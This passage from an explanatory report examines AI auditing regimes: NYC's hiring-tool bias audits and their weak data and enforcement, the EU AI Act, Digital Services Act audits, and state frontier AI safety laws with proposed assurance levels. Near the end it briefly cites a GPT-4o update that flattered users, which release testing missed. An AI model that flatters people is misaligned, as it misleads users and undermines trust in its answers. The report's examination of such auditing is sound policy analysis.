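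The results look more reassuring when counted by ratio than by audit. *Null Compliance* analysed 13 distinct reports, in which 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their audits. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit reported 30 ratios, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 70 per cent of audits would contain at least one below 0.8. Some low ratios will be chance results for small groups.

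The data behind the ratios are often weak. The city lets auditors pool records from several employers, even if those employers used the tool for different kinds of job. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' records, and one that has used it can do the same if it contributes its own. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

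If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, but the city sets no standards for that data. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would give every group about the same result however the real tool scored them.

Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. The city forbids auditors to infer these details, so such applicants drop out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter. Suppose the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ people known to belong to a group, and $x$ further applicants have no recorded group. The group's true selection rate then lies within these limits:

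$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le SR \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

If the CV tool passes 200 of 400 men and 135 of 300 women, the impact ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants had no recorded sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be from 34 to 59 per cent, depending on how many of them passed. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be from 0.68 to 1.18.

On that extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the unrecorded applicants had the same mix of groups as the recorded ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The second assumption is more realistic, though it still assumes the worst about how the tool treated the unrecorded applicants.

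The city defines the impact ratio so that it cannot exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits reported at least one higher value, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Yearly repetition was also inconsistent, as the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law had been ineffective between July 2023 and June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

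The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out companies that needed an audit and never had one, which may be the more common violation.

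The department relied mainly on complaints to find those, and it received very few. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer in question. Better call handling would have a limited effect, since applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

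The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes how the department also made little use of the technical help available from the city's technology office. This matters because whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer weighs its output, which a posted summary seldom shows.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, or to fully investigate the Comptroller's potential cases. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which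 sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.)

Enforcement may become stricter. In 2026 the department gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

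None of this expands what the audit must cover. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still links to the 2021 law and the original rule. The EEOC's proposal to end EEO-1 reports could force a revision, because the law defines its groups by reference to those reports.

Other states have preferred notices to audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut will require written notices from October 2027. Its courts may consider an employer's bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to audit even though they don't have to.

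### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more of a system than Local Law 144 does. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

The provider must examine the training and test data for errors, gaps and possible biases, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. A data auditor would check much the same things. The system must also be appropriately accurate, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become later inputs, as happened in the simulated police patrols.

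The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the deployer must assign competent staff to oversee it. While the system is in service, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

For most stand-alone systems, the provider checks all this itself before the sale. It writes the technical documentation, assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. This applies to hiring, credit and benefits tools. Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, such an assessment counts as an audit only if the people who carry it out are adequately separate from the engineers. A city that builds its own fraud model, as Amsterdam did, would be both provider and deployer, so it would assess itself twice.

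An outside check is compulsory in fewer cases. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need one unless they have fully applied official technical standards. AI that is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one needs an outside check if the product already required outside certification. Notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has authorised to certify products, carry out the checks.

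A notified body that examines an AI system's documentation can have full access to the training and test data. It can also examine the model's internals, but only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Most auditors get much less access. But the notified body certifies a product, which can perform differently at each site. Even if Epic's sepsis model had been certified, for example, a hospital would still have had to find out which alert threshold suited its patients.

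National authorities can inspect high-risk systems later and demand the provider's documents and data. But they choose when to do this, so many systems may never receive an outside check.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as the trade association Leaseurope confirms. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the changes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* as mainly about deadlines and who supervises what.

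Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports an amendment that directly affects audits by widening the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. European law restricts the use of records on matters such as ethnicity and health. The amendment permits some of this use, but it doesn't help where the records were never collected.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether each platform or search engine has met its legal duties. These duties include assessing and reducing the risks that its recommendation algorithms and other systems create, for instance for minors or elections.

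The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data. The auditor delivers an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain anything it could not examine. The platform then publishes the report and an account of how it has responded to the recommendations. It may remove confidential information from the published report.

This is closest to a system audit, repeated at fixed intervals. The auditor can get access to documents, staff and software that outside researchers never see. But the auditor judges compliance, and a platform can assess its risks diligently and still have a harmful product. The platform could also receive a positive opinion even if no one has run an experiment on real users, like the one Lam and colleagues ran with advertisements.

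### Frontier developers

US states have begun to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Under both laws, developers write their own frameworks, judge their own compliance and report their own incidents. The state can penalise false statements but does not require an independent auditor to check for them.

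Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, makes the state the third with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It otherwise closely follows the other two states' laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect, and applies to developers with more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones.

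Few companies will need an audit under the Illinois law at first, because it applies to developers whose models took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of such models today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law also covers developers based outside Illinois if they make their models accessible to users there.

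Cooley (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from describing safety procedures to demonstrating that they work as intended. This is a real improvement on self-reporting, but a compliance audit mainly examines procedures rather than the model, so it is not a data, model or system audit. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had followed its release process would have found nothing wrong with the GPT-4o update, because that process included no test for flattery.

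Developers may publish redacted reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, so the public will also see only part of the evidence. If developers redact as heavily as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, readers will learn the auditor's conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it.

### Proposed levels of assurance

Two companies could both report passing a yearly audit even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent several months with the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. It treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal.

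At higher levels, auditors look more deeply and more often. According to The Decoder, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders run limited tests with restricted access to the model. Level 4, the highest, is meant to be "treaty-grade", which implies assurance strong enough for countries to rely on in an agreement with one another. It would involve continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

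Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched a non-profit called AVERI the same month to campaign for such audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit if audits became standard. These ties are a reason for someone other than AVERI to decide which level a company has reached, though they don't undermine the idea of grading audits by depth.

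### Objections to mandatory audits

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, standards and open-source development, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

Liability can discourage honest audits. *Null Compliance* notes that employers who publish a bias audit might face claims under other laws, and that no federal body has offered them protection. A legislature could bar some audit findings from use in court, but the people harmed would lose evidence they need. Requiring the full audit to go to a regulator and a summary to the public would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

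The lack of standards is the harder problem. Local Law 144 specifies an exact metric, yet many auditors calculated it differently. Auditors of frontier safety have no comparable metric, so two competent firms could reach different verdicts on the same company. Waiting for a complete standard also has a drawback, because standards usually develop through practice. The first Illinois audits don't start until 2028, which leaves time to agree on at least the minimum access auditors get and the contents of a report.

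The revenue threshold in Illinois spares small open-source developers the cost of an audit. But it doesn't settle what an auditor should examine when a large company releases a model that anyone can modify and can no longer control how people use it.

Another objection is that a required audit can create false confidence. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were free of "any biases", although the published version gave no group sizes. One auditor passed tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

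They recommend that employers submit each audit to the regulator in a standard format, and that the regulator keep every version of each audit in one public place. They don't conclude that legislatures should stop requiring audits. These changes would expose weak audits sooner. To find missing audits, the regulator would also need a list of who uses the tools, which New York City does not have.
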